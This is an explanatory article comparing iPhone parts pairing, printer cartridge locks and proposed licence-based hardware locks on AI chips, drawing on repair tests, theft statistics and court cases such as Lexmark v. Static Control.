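# Parts Pairing and AI Chip Licensing: What Repair History Shows About Lock-in and Owner Control

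## What parts pairing is and what an AI chip licence would do

In parts pairing, a manufacturer uses software to link a component to one device, so that a replacement works fully only once the manufacturer has approved it. Makers of phones, game consoles, televisions and chainsaws use it. AI policy researchers have proposed something related for AI accelerators ("AI chips"), the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Such a chip would compute only while it held a valid licence, a signed message that gives approval.

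Swapping phone screens shows how pairing works. Soon after the iPhone 14 came out, iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells parts (and so has a commercial interest in the matter), took two phones of the same model and swapped their genuine components one at a time. With the screens swapped, the phones still worked, but they showed a warning about genuine parts and lost automatic brightness and True Tone, which adjusts the display's colours to the surrounding light. Apple has since loosened the system, and owners of the iPhone 15 and later can restore most such functions with Repair Assistant, a free program on the phone. iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores* raised the iPhone 15 from 4 to 7 out of 10 for that reason, but found that parts taken from other phones still lacked full function in the iPhone 12, 13 and 14.

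Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a licence for AI chips, a small file that would let one chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip would count down as it worked, then halt at zero and do no further computation unless it found another licence. This would happen even if no part had broken or been replaced. The design is still a proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI chips by technical feasibility and put enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature.

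### Serial numbers, pairing and calibration

Both examples depend on serialisation, which means giving a component a unique number that the device's software can read. In a phone, the number is often stored in a microcontroller on the part, sometimes no bigger than a grain of rice, which passes it to the main board. Even iFixit's *How Parts Pairing Kills Independent Repair* treats this as harmless on its own. Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld game console, lists its parts' numbers in the settings, and an exact inventory can make a repair easier.

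With pairing, the phone compares the serial numbers its parts report with a stored record, and withholds functions or shows a warning if they differ. On the iPhone 14, only Apple's service software could rewrite that record. This restriction was a design choice. CLASP's *How part pairing is jeopardising the independent repair of smartphones* points out that a manufacturer could let people enter a new part's number through a menu on the phone, but manufacturers often put that step in a separate program, which they can reserve for authorised technicians.

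Missing calibration data can also cause lost functions. Displays and light sensors vary slightly from unit to unit, so the factory measures each one and stores correction values for it. According to Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024), an iPhone without the values for its screen cannot interpret the light sensor's data, which impairs True Tone and automatic brightness. Apple keeps the values on its own servers, partly because a memory chip on the part could fail. To the owner, missing calibration data and a deliberate refusal look much the same, since in both cases a genuine screen lacks a function that only the manufacturer can restore. A better test is whether anyone with a working part can get the data, and on what terms.

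Firmware is the software stored inside a chip or component that starts it up and runs its basic operations. A manufacturer can usually replace firmware after the sale, so it can add, tighten or remove a lock long after the owner bought the device. CLASP describes phones that lost functions through a software update well after a repair. Petrie would use firmware updates to add licensing to AI chips that customers already own, and thought in 2024 that this might take a year in the best case.

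### How a chip checks an approval

Anyone can write a file that looks like permission for a chip to run for another week, so the chip uses a digital signature to tell a real permission from a forged one. The signer has two mathematically related numbers: a private key, which produces signatures and is kept secret, and a public key, which can only check signatures and which anyone may have. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists protection of authenticity and integrity but not of confidentiality, so a signed licence need not be secret. The chip doesn't need to contain a secret to check a licence either, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no key for making licences, as Petrie (2025) observed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Whoever issues the licences holds the private key, usually called the signing key.

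A signature does not stop an owner from using a genuine licence more than once or on several chips. The 2024 design therefore adds two more numbers to each licence. The device number must match the chip's own, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.

These checks run in firmware, so an owner who could load different firmware could skip them. Secure boot prevents this by having the chip check the firmware's signature at start-up and run only firmware signed by an approved party, normally the manufacturer. Secure boot alone would still accept old firmware that the manufacturer signed before the lock existed, so chips also record the lowest version they may run, and this minimum can only be raised.

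Fuses make such a record possible. A fuse is a microscopic element that the chip can change only once, and a row of them can store a firmware version, a count of used licences or the fact that a lock is on. A chip has a limited number of fuses, and Petrie guessed that an existing AI chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare, in which case each licence would have to last longer.

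In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a report about its identity, firmware or state. An outsider checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer has on file. A licence issuer could require such a report before sending the next licence, as evidence that the owner had used up the earlier ones and was not stockpiling them.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features that licensing would need. Google, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But the commercial versions mostly do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a smuggler's customer might be such an attacker.

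### Five questions for any lock

The same techniques can serve an owner, a manufacturer or a government, so knowing that a device uses signatures and fuses is little help in judging how its lock affects people. The table applies five more useful questions to the two opening examples.

| Question | iPhone screen | AI chip licence (Petrie's 2024 design) |
|---|---|---|
| What does the lock identify? | One screen, by its serial number | One chip, by its device number |
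| What does the device check? | Whether the screen's number matches the phone's record | The licence's signature, device number, licence number and allowance |
| Who holds the signing key? | Apple controls approval through its own software and servers | A regulator for licences, the manufacturer for firmware |
| What happens on failure? | The screen works, but without True Tone and automatic brightness, and a warning appears | The chip stops computing |
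| How can the owner get the lock released? | Run Repair Assistant (iPhone 15 and later); on older models, fit a screen bought from Apple | Obtain another licence |

More than one party can hold a signing key that controls the chip. In Petrie's design, the chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. The manufacturer, or a thief who had stolen its key, could therefore release a version with a different regulator's key or with no licence check. Petrie left open which body should decide on licences, but advised against giving chip makers that role because they have a conflict of interest.

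Release can also be harder in practice than in theory. Repair Assistant requires a Wi-Fi connection, and according to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*, an owner who lacks the necessary account information may be unable to unlock a part that came from someone else's phone. Apple introduced that restriction to make stolen phones less valuable as a source of parts, but it also affects honest buyers if a part's previous owner forgot to switch the protection off. An AI chip's licence depends on the link between the data centre and the issuer, which can fail. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes making licences valid for days at a time, long enough to repair the connection or, in an emergency, to carry the licences in by hand on a storage device.

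### Four kinds of lock

People often use "pairing", "lock-in" and "kill switch" loosely for arrangements that restrict quite different things.

A component-to-device lock ties one part to one machine. Examples include the iPhone's screen and the Xbox One's disc drive, which Microsoft paired with the console's motherboard to prevent piracy. An owner could not replace a broken drive with one from another Xbox, because only Microsoft's factories could pair the new drive with the motherboard.

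A device-to-supplier lock ties a machine to a brand of supplies. iFixit's examples include HP printers that showed error messages when owners used other companies' ink, and a Keurig machine that restricted which coffee its owner could brew. Any approved cartridge works in any printer of the right model. Owners encounter this lock at every refill, but they may not notice a component lock for years, until something breaks.

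A device-to-workload lock restricts what the machine may do. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips, so the chips had to distinguish mining from other work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a much more ambitious version for AI, in which a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, could enforce rules about the chip's behaviour, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model.

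A device-to-licence lock makes a machine's operation depend on a permission that expires. It need not check what the machine is being used for, which is one reason Petrie expected it to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limits. CNAS calls such permissions "operating licenses", which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and compares them to the keys that unlock commercial software.

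One product can have several of these locks. An iPhone pairs its parts and uses a separate mechanism to block unauthorised applications, so a complaint about one is not evidence about the other.

Pairing is usually a one-time approval. Once the phone has accepted a screen, the screen keeps working without further action from Apple, later updates aside. A licence is a recurring approval, and the chip is deliberately designed to stop if the issuer does nothing. As Petrie explains in the 2025 paper, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place, so the chip has to stay off unless permission keeps arriving. The paper's design spreads thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each of which starts with no allowance whenever the power comes on. An issuer's breakdown therefore has the same effect as a refusal. If someone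 destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

Parts pairing and chip licensing can overlap. A licence whose allowance lasted longer than the chip would amount to a one-time approval, and pairing would be close to a licence if the manufacturer rechecked every part at each software update.

### Why AI chips attract these proposals

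Developers build AI systems out of data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, but chips are expensive physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that this makes computing power an unusually good point of control. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Sellers can keep chips from particular buyers, and officials can measure how much computing power someone has. A small number of companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so a rule that applied to those companies would cover nearly every advanced chip. CNAS adds that these companies are in a handful of allied countries, which reduces the number of governments that would have to agree.

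The more immediate motive is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China, but smugglers have moved chips regardless. An ordinary export rule gives little control over a chip that has already crossed the border. A licence requirement would keep some control, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its allowance ran out unless the holder could deceive the issuer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, as a supplement to export controls and not a replacement. Petrie suggested that manufacturers might accept the mechanism if it let them sell to customers they could not otherwise supply under the rules.

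Some proposals go further and would use chips to limit dangerous training or enforce treaties between states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that within one country, cloud companies could verify how customers use AI chips, so the case for hardware is stronger where there is no intermediary that everyone trusts. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, and they recommended excluding small-scale computing. These schemes rely on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari judges that the window in which this makes them workable is narrowing, while the most important mechanisms still need years of development.

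## iPhone parts that need Apple's approval

Apple first paired an iPhone part in 2013, the fingerprint sensor in the iPhone 5s, and later did the same with screens, batteries and cameras. Pairing on iPhones is unusually well documented because iFixit has tested each generation of the phone and Apple has published a long defence of the practice.

### Replacing a screen or battery

If an owner replaces a cracked iPhone 14 screen with a genuine one from another iPhone 14, the new screen's serial number does not match the one stored in an encrypted area of the main processor's memory. Apple approves the new screen through a step it calls System Configuration. According to iFixit, Apple's software gives the processor decryption keys that let it overwrite the old number with the new one.

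When Apple started selling parts to the public in 2022, customers had to tell it about each repair in advance. To order a screen, they gave the phone's serial number, and Apple matched the screen to that phone. After fitting it, they contacted Apple by phone or chat, gave the invoice number and waited while an employee ran the software to approve the screen. In June 2023, MacRumors reported that Apple had begun letting customers start this step themselves from the phone's diagnostics mode. Apple still approved only screens it had sold for that particular phone, which ruled out Apple-made screens taken from broken iPhones.

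The same step fetches the screen's calibration data from Apple's servers. Apple has no such data for another company's part, so the phone uses the settings it already has or a default.

Without approval, a swapped iPhone 14 battery still powered the phone, but the owner could no longer see how worn the battery was. Phones also show a notice about an unknown part when first unlocked after the repair and again five days later, according to Apple's *About iPhone Parts and Service History*. Some parts work at first and then fail after a software update, and the best-known failure of this kind disabled whole phones. These delayed failures are worse for a repair shop because the customer has already paid and left.

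### Error 53

The phones affected by "Error 53" worked until their owners connected them to a computer to install iOS 8 or iOS 9, or to restore factory settings. They then displayed the error and became unusable. Roberts (2016), in *Apple Wins Case Over 'Error 53' Wiped iPhones*, described the cause as an over-zealous security feature that reacted when a technician outside Apple had repaired the Touch ID fingerprint sensor. Apple told *The Guardian* that it paired the sensor with the phone. Fortune (2016) reported that some owners said Apple had told them to buy a new phone.

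On 19 February 2016 Apple released an update that turned off the check and made the phones usable again, so it could evidently have kept them working all along. Its present policy is much narrower. If a phone detects another company's fingerprint or face sensor, it does not use that sensor for unlocking or payments, but the rest of the phone still works.

American owners had little success in court. Courthouse News reported that in June 2016 a federal judge in California dismissed a class action because the complaint did not explain how Apple's statements had misled anyone, though the judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. According to AppleInsider, the judge also found no evidence that Apple had known about the fault when it advertised the phones, and noted that Apple had already offered a software fix and reimbursed owners for repairs.

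In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018), a case brought by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Apple to pay A$9 million. Apple admitted that its staff had led at least 275 customers to believe they had no right to a free remedy because someone else had repaired their phones. Under Apple's internal guidance, a phone was not eligible for service, in or out of warranty, if an unauthorised shop had replaced its display. An outside repair did not by itself cancel a customer's legal rights. According to the ACCC, after it notified Apple of the investigation, Apple began a programme offering a replacement, refund or reimbursement to all of the roughly 5,000 Australians affected.

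The penalty was for what Apple told its customers. Neither court decided whether a manufacturer may design a phone to reject a part, so Apple could still pair more parts.

### iFixit's swap tests

iFixit swaps genuine parts between new phones, so wear and poor manufacturing cannot explain a lost function, and software is the likely cause. For the iPhone 14, iFixit waited several weeks after the launch so that Apple could fix early bugs, and tested the standard and Pro models separately because their interiors differ. In later tests it swapped the main circuit boards instead, which makes every other part look like a replacement at once. The method is expensive, and iFixit spent more than $10,000 on phones within a few days, according to HotHardware's *iPhone 15 Pro Max Slammed In Teardown Analysis*. Apple's 2024 defence supports some of the results, since it acknowledged the two most common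 losses, True Tone and battery readings.

Mickle, Koeze and Chen (2023), in *You Paid $1,000 for an iPhone, but Apple Still Controls It*, used these tests to count the parts that could cause problems when swapped. In 2016 they found only one, the home button, which contained the fingerprint sensor. They found three in 2017 and seven in 2023. The seven were the face or fingerprint sensor, the display, the battery, the front and rear cameras, the vibration motor and the lidar distance sensor.

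The count gives every fault equal weight, so a persistent alert counts as much as a dead camera. It also includes the vibration motor, which failed in only some swaps, and lidar, which only the Pro models have. Even so, the count has clearly risen, and some of the increase affected phones that people already owned. Apple began pairing batteries through a software update, after the public learned that it had been slowing down phones with old batteries.

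iFixit had at first excused the paired fingerprint and face sensors as security measures and left its repairability scores alone. In 2022 it gave the iPhone 14 a 7 out of 10, largely because a new internal frame had cut the price of a rear-glass repair from as much as $549 to $169. About a year later iFixit lowered the score to 4, though the hardware had not changed. Independent repairers had complained that a phone could be easy to open and still impossible to repair fully without Apple, and a new scoring system took that into account.

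Mickle and colleagues reported that a replacement screen cost nearly $300 through Apple's approved channels, about $100 more than an independent shop charged for one made by another company.

### Used parts and Repair Assistant

Apple (2024) announced in April that it would accept used genuine parts in some iPhone models from that autumn. Calibration would run on the phone, and customers would no longer need to give a serial number to order most parts. In June, Apple added that owners would be able to switch on True Tone with a third-party screen, at whatever quality the screen allowed, and that phones would show the health of a third-party battery with a note that Apple could not verify that information.

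Repair Assistant, which carries out the new process, arrived with iOS 18 in September 2024 and worked badly at first. Two iFixit employees tried it on iPhone 15 models. One phone kept restarting until the tester put its original circuit board back. The other tester failed repeatedly and suspected that the software could not get past the log-in page on the office Wi-Fi. After switching networks, that tester calibrated the rear camera. Neither tester could get Face ID to work. A later test on the iPhone 16 went smoothly, though Apple's instructions still rule out networks with a log-in page.

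In 2026, Repair Assistant covers the iPhone 12 and later, the third-generation iPhone SE and several recent iPads. On the iPhone 16 and later, it can finish repairs to the battery, display, front and rear cameras, enclosure and, on most models, the back glass. Apple lists five kinds of part for the iPhone 14 and 15, four for the iPhone 12 and 13, and two for the SE. Owners can reuse parts from another phone only on the iPhone 15 and later. To complete a repair, they must also install the latest version of iOS, even if they have avoided updating.

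Except for Face ID and Touch ID, a part on most models still works after an unfinished repair, though perhaps less well. Apple is stricter with the iPhone 18 Pro, whose camera does not work at all until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. In *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye*, Chamberlain (2026) took apart that phone's new main camera and found six moving blades, each about as thin as a human hair, that control how much light enters. This mechanism may well need calibration, but a badly calibrated camera could still take pictures, and Apple does not explain why it disables the camera completely.

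### Apple's reasons, part by part

Apple gives three main reasons for pairing: protecting biometric data, calibrating parts and letting people know which parts are in a phone. Each reason applies much better to some parts than to others. The table compares these reasons with what happened when iFixit swapped genuine parts between iPhone 14s.

| Part | Result of the swap | Apple's main reason | Does the reason justify the result? |
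|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID sensor and front camera | Both stopped working | A false sensor could expose private data | For unlocking and payments, yes; for taking photographs, no |
| Screen | No True Tone or automatic brightness; warning | The screen and light sensor need matching data | Only if nobody can supply the data |
| Battery | No health readings; warning | Fire risk and falsified readings | It justifies a warning |
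| Rear camera | Worked, with a warning at every start | The owner should know the part's origin | It justifies a label in the settings |
| Speakers, vibration motor, back glass | Worked normally | None needed | No restriction to justify |

The biometric argument is the most convincing. The phone uses data from its fingerprint or face sensor to decide whether to unlock, so a doctored sensor could in principle send false data or copy the owner's data. Apple cites security researchers who used external hardware in 2023 to get past three popular fingerprint sensors. Those sensors were in PCs, so the research shows that this kind of attack is possible, but not that it works on an iPhone.

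A secure link also does not require buying a new part from Apple. The company announced in 2024 that future iPhones would accept used biometric sensors, and its instructions now cover calibrating Face ID and Touch ID parts after a repair. The security argument also does not explain why the front camera stops working. Apple wrote that cameras and buttons keep working when it disables another company's sensor, but when iFixit's testers swapped genuine parts in the iPhone 14 and iPhone 15, the front camera stopped working.

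Calibration is necessary, but it only requires data. A screen's correction values would be useless to a thief or a spy, so there is no security reason to restrict them. Apple argued that no default calibration was possible for True Tone on other companies' screens, but in the same document it promised to let owners turn True Tone on and judge the result for themselves, a choice it could have offered earlier.

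Apple cites tests of 33 brands of replacement batteries by UL Solutions, a product-safety company. In these tests, 88% of the batteries caught fire or exploded at least once under conditions that original batteries must survive. This is a good reason to tell owners when a battery is not Apple's. But hiding the battery's health readings did not make it safer, and Apple still let the phone run on it. Apple also found used batteries being sold as new, with altered readings. A note that the readings are unverified warns owners about this, and Apple adopted one.

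Wanting to know which parts are in a phone is a stronger reason for serialisation than for pairing. Phones now have a repair history that labels parts as genuine, used, unknown or unverified. A second-hand buyer can check this history, and the labels themselves do not disable any functions.

Apple also denies that pairing is meant to push customers towards its own repair service. It says that it does less than a third of out-of-warranty repairs, and that most out-of-warranty repairs use other companies' parts. These figures show that pairing has not closed the repair market, but they don't include how much Apple earns from selling parts to other repair shops, or how many people gave up on a repair because of the price or a lost function.

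### Theft

Unlike a calibration step, an anti-theft lock has to require more than possession of the phone to release it, because a thief has the phone too. Proposals to make smuggled AI chips useless use the same principle.

Apple introduced Activation Lock with iOS 7 in the autumn of 2013. It turns on when the owner enables Find My, Apple's tracking service. A thief then cannot erase and reactivate the phone without the owner's account password or the phone's passcode. Reported thefts fell quickly after the feature was introduced. In London, the number of smartphones stolen from people dropped 40% in 2014, according to *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015).

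The San Francisco figures are more informative, because SFBay published counts for iPhones and for all smartphones. Subtracting one from the other gives the count for other makes:

| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

Nearly all of the fall was in iPhone robberies. A general decline in street crime, or better policing, would have reduced robberies of other phones too, so these numbers are fairly strong evidence that the lock reduced robberies. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) quoted New York's attorney general as suggesting that criminals had moved on to phones without kill switches. Thefts of Samsung phones had risen 12% in San Francisco while iPhone thefts fell 38%. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected that such percentages mean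 little without the underlying numbers. But over the full year, robberies of other makes in San Francisco did not rise.

Early data from London support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Ruda, Bradon and Halpern (2014) analysed more than 100,000 phone thefts in *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft*. They reported that in the 100 days after iOS 7 appeared, thefts of Apple phones fell from about twice the number of Samsung thefts to about one and a half times. A reader pointed out in the comments that, on their own chart, Apple thefts fell from about 155 a day to 120 while Samsung thefts stayed between 40 and 50, so the ratio went from roughly four to roughly three. Apple thefts still fell by more than a fifth. But iOS 7 also made a passcode the default, and the researchers credited its security features in general, so Activation Lock may explain only part of the drop.

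Minnesota passed the first kill-switch law in 2014, after the technology had appeared, though MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) noted that its text did not strictly require a kill switch. California's stronger law required manufacturers to turn the feature on by default in new phones from July 2015, as Fortune (2014) reported. American smartphone thefts had already fallen from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*, so the California law cannot have caused that drop. Some of the drop may have been a return to normal after an unusual year, because the 2013 figure was nearly double the 2012 figure.

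Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell another 22% from 2015 to 2016, to half their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). This fits the idea that locks turned on by default protected more makes of phone. ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco, but not on BART* (2017) reported that the improvement did not extend to BART, the region's commuter railway.

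Activation Lock did not end phone theft. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, a decade after the feature arrived. The total fell to 71,867 in 2025, and the count for the first eight months of 2026 was 39,793, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*.

Policing is a serious rival explanation for this later fall. Tahir (2026), in *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft*, reported that officers had broken up a gang responsible for 40% of the offences. The police also arrested more than 700 people in September, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), but that was too late to affect the January-to-August count. Apple also shared data with the police on what happens to stolen handsets. Officers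 called this a significant reason for an 18% fall in iPhone theft in a year, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).

### Locked parts and the cost to refurbishers

All of this evidence concerns locks on whole phones. Whether locking parts deters theft further is a separate question, which came up when Oregon considered banning parts pairing. iFixit's *Banning Parts Pairing Won’t Lead to More iPhone Theft* argued that the ban would not affect Activation Lock or the list of stolen phones that mobile networks refuse to connect. At that time, a stolen screen had the same limitations as any other swapped screen, and the buyer got no warning that it was stolen. Criminal workshops could also buy equipment to reprogram the parts. Many thieves did not need to dismantle phones, because they watched people enter their passcodes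 in bars, then stole the phones and erased them.

iFixit added that a system really designed to stop the trade in stolen parts would check each part against Apple's records of locked phones. Apple soon built something close to that. Since iOS 18, a phone that detects a part from a locked or lost iPhone has shown a "Locked To Owner" message and asked for the previous owner's account details, as Android Authority reported. Without them it restricts the part's calibration. This makes stolen parts less attractive, so iFixit's reply no longer holds on that point. How much theft it prevents is unclear. London's recent falls came after the change, but also during the police campaign and Apple's data-sharing.

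The new rule hurts people who deal in legitimate phones. Owners often sell or donate a device without turning Activation Lock off, so recyclers shred working phones and laptops that they cannot unlock. Before 2024, a refurbisher could still take such a phone apart and sell the pieces on the same terms as any others. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, objected that the rule condemned every part inside a locked phone as well. When iFixit tested a display and battery from a phone it owned, both came up as locked and worked fully only after the tester logged in to the old account.

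Free Geek, a charity in Portland that repairs donated electronics, received thousands of iPhones in 2022 and put only 280 back into use. Its technology director told Mickle and colleagues that Apple's software made the phones too difficult to service. Apple has since released Repair Assistant, which should help with newer models if donors remember to unlock them. iFixit wants Apple to give legitimate refurbishers a way to clear the lock. To be safe, that process would have to distinguish donated phones from stolen ones, perhaps by contacting the last registered owner and waiting for an objection.

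### Why Apple changed, and what it still controls

John Ternus, then Apple's head of hardware engineering, denied that Oregon's law had prompted the change on used parts and said his team had been working on it for about two years, according to iMore's *iPhone parts pairing doesn't 'block third-party parts from working'*. iFixit credited new laws in Oregon, Colorado and the European Union. Both accounts could be partly right. Reusing biometric sensors securely is difficult, so two years of work is believable. Offering True Tone on other companies' screens looks more like a response to the law, because Apple opposed Oregon's ban on pairing earlier in 2024 and made this concession after the ban passed.

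Owners of recent iPhones can now do most of what the lock used to prevent, without buying the part from Apple or speaking to its staff. Apple still decides which models and parts Repair Assistant supports, and it can make the consequences of an unfinished repair worse with each new phone, as it did with the iPhone 18 Pro's camera. It also runs the servers that hold the calibration data. In 2023, iFixit asked what would happen when Apple stopped supporting an old model and switched off its servers. Parts that the phone had already accepted should keep working, but a genuine screen fitted after that would be unable to get its calibration data.

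## Printer cartridges and the law against breaking locks

Printer makers were blocking other companies' supplies about a decade before Apple paired its first iPhone part. In some of the disputes, judges had to decide whether a manufacturer that builds a lock can also legally stop others from bypassing it.

### How a printer checks a cartridge

The toner cartridges for some Lexmark laser printers of the early 2000s contained a small chip, which Sutton (2004) described in a federal appeals court opinion, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* Whenever someone turned the printer on or shut its door, the printer and the chip each ran the same calculation on data in the chip's memory, using a published formula called SHA-1. If the two results differed, the printer displayed an error message and would not print.

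Because the formula was public, the lock depended on a secret shared by the printer and the cartridge's chip. Anyone who extracts such a secret can make new cartridges that pass the check. The signed licences proposed for AI chips avoid this weakness because the AI chip needs only a public key.

A rival designs its cartridge chip to pass the check that the printer uses at the time. The manufacturer can later send the printer new firmware with a different check that its own chips pass and the rival's chips fail. HP warns customers in a document about its printers that the authentication process can change during a printer's life. A cartridge with another company's chip may therefore work for a while and then stop, even though nothing in the cartridge has changed. Most HP printers let the owner choose whether to install an update, but owners who join the company's Instant Ink programme have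 to accept automatic updates.

These locks tie a printer to a supplier, but HP also has a setting closer to parts pairing. Toner Buzz's *Grrr! HP Printer Owners Outraged By Update That Blocks Non-HP Cartridges*, a toner seller's blog post, describes Cartridge Protection, which registers a cartridge to one printer.

### Lexmark v. Static Control

Lexmark sold some cartridges at a discount to business customers who agreed to use them once and return them empty. The terms were on the box, and a chip enforced them by making the printer reject a refilled cartridge. Lexmark also sold full-price cartridges that anyone could refill. Static Control Components, a company in North Carolina, made a chip that passed Lexmark's check and sold it to businesses that refilled the discounted cartridges. Lexmark sued in December 2002, and a district court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips while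 the case went on. In October 2004 the appeals court overturned that order.

Lexmark's copyright claim concerned a tiny program on the cartridge chip that estimated how much toner was left. Static Control had copied it exactly. The program had two versions, one of 37 bytes and the other of 55. The printer also used the program for a second check. After the first check, it downloaded the program, calculated a number from all its bytes and compared that number with a value stored elsewhere on the chip. If anyone changed a single byte without also correcting the stored value, the printer stopped.

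The claim failed because of this second function. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses something, but it generally doesn't protect code that a competitor must reproduce to make a compatible product. Static Control's expert testified that working out a new stored value was computationally impossible without information that Lexmark had not disclosed, and Lexmark did not refute this. Lexmark pointed out that it had inserted its stock ticker, LXK, into the program as a creative touch, but this did not help because the printer used those bytes in its calculation too.

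The judges disagreed about how strong this evidence was. The district court thought Static Control could have found a working value by trying at most 256 combinations, in which case copying the program was convenient but not necessary. Judge Feikens, who dissented on the copyright claim, thought the evidence could support a finding that rivals had a practical way to make compatible cartridges without copying. The majority left the question open for a later stage of the case.

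Lexmark also relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It argued that its check guarded the printer's much larger program, which controls the motor and paper feed. Copyright protected that program, but the check only stopped the printer from working. Anyone who bought a printer could still read the program directly from its memory, because Lexmark had not encrypted it. Sutton compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front. The court added that running the program only operates a machine, whereas playing a locked DVD produces a film, which copyright also protects.

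The ruling allowed Static Control to resume selling its chips while the case continued. It did not require Lexmark to remove the check, publish it or keep it unchanged in future printers. Under its reasoning, a manufacturer might also get a better result next time by encrypting the program. Judge Merritt, who agreed with the outcome, warned that companies could use longer programs, or close off other ways of reading them, to gain monopolies over replacement parts. Merritt would have required a manufacturer to show that its rival broke the lock in order to pirate a copyrighted work, but the majority did not adopt that test.

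### Impression Products v. Lexmark

Lexmark later sued Impression Products and other companies for infringing its patents on the cartridges. The companies had bought empty cartridges that Lexmark had sold under its discount scheme, then refilled and resold them. They had also imported cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad.

The case depended on exhaustion, the rule that a patent owner's rights over an item end when the owner sells it. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that a sale ends all patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the seller states and wherever the sale takes place. Rantanen, on the patent-law blog Patently-O, reports votes of 8–0 on domestic sales and 7–1 on foreign ones. Lexmark therefore could not use a patent suit to enforce the single-use condition.

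Lexmark may still be able to enforce the condition under contract law against the customer who agreed to it, as the law firm Taft noted. Contract law is much less useful against a refiller, who bought the empty cartridge from someone else and made no agreement with Lexmark.

The decision also did not bar Lexmark from using restriction chips. According to Taft, Impression had to alter the chip before it could refill and resell a cartridge. The right to resell would have been of little use if Impression had lacked the technical skill to do that. Lexmark lost two legal tools in these cases, but neither court ordered it to stop making locks.

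Exhaustion would probably have a similar, limited effect on AI chips, though this is an inference. A company that sold a chip could not use its patents to enforce a ban on resale, but it could still build in a licence check or rent out the chip instead of selling it. Because exhaustion limits patent owners' rights, it would not help a buyer who broke a government's export restrictions.

### HP's Dynamic Security

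In September 2016, some HP OfficeJet printers rejected non-HP cartridges because of a feature that HP calls Dynamic Security. Many owners saw a false message that the cartridge was damaged. Australia's ACCC found that HP had installed the feature in some printers before selling them and added it to others through firmware updates.

HP's Dynamic Security blocks cartridges with non-HP chips or modified circuitry. HP says an update can block "cartridges that work today". Refilled cartridges still work if they keep their original HP chip. Fortune (2016) reported that some other companies' cartridges also kept working because their makers had licensed the chip from HP.

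HP's stated reasons are quality, security and intellectual property. The quality argument is hard to reconcile with the check, which identifies the chip but doesn't test the ink. A poor refill with an HP chip therefore passes, while good ink with another chip fails. HP's warranty also excludes damage caused by another company's cartridge, which is a less drastic protection against bad ink.

A malicious cartridge chip could in principle exploit a fault in the printer software that reads it. Murrell (2025), in *HP and Dead Printers*, quoted an Ars Technica report that security experts saw virtually no reason for printer users to worry about hacking through ink. The lock would also be an incomplete defence, because the printer must exchange data with a chip before rejecting it. Fixing the faulty software would protect the printer whichever cartridge the owner used.

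HP's intellectual property argument is stronger. Its chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, said in 2016 that the blocked cartridges infringed HP's rights, and Fortune reported that their makers used cloned versions of HP's chip. But Static Control's chip also contained copied code, and Lexmark still lost on appeal. By blocking the cartridges itself, HP avoids proving infringement in court. According to TechSpot, critics suspect that HP wants more income from ink because it sells its printers at low margins.

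HP has faced legal action over the feature in at least two countries. In Australia, it admitted that it had probably broken consumer law by not telling customers about the restriction. It agreed to pay A$50 to each customer whose cartridge it had blocked. The ACCC estimated that HP had sold about 220,000 printers and that more than 2,000 people were affected, for a total of over A$100,000. HP also had to disclose the restriction on packaging and at the point of sale, and it released firmware that removed the feature from certain models.

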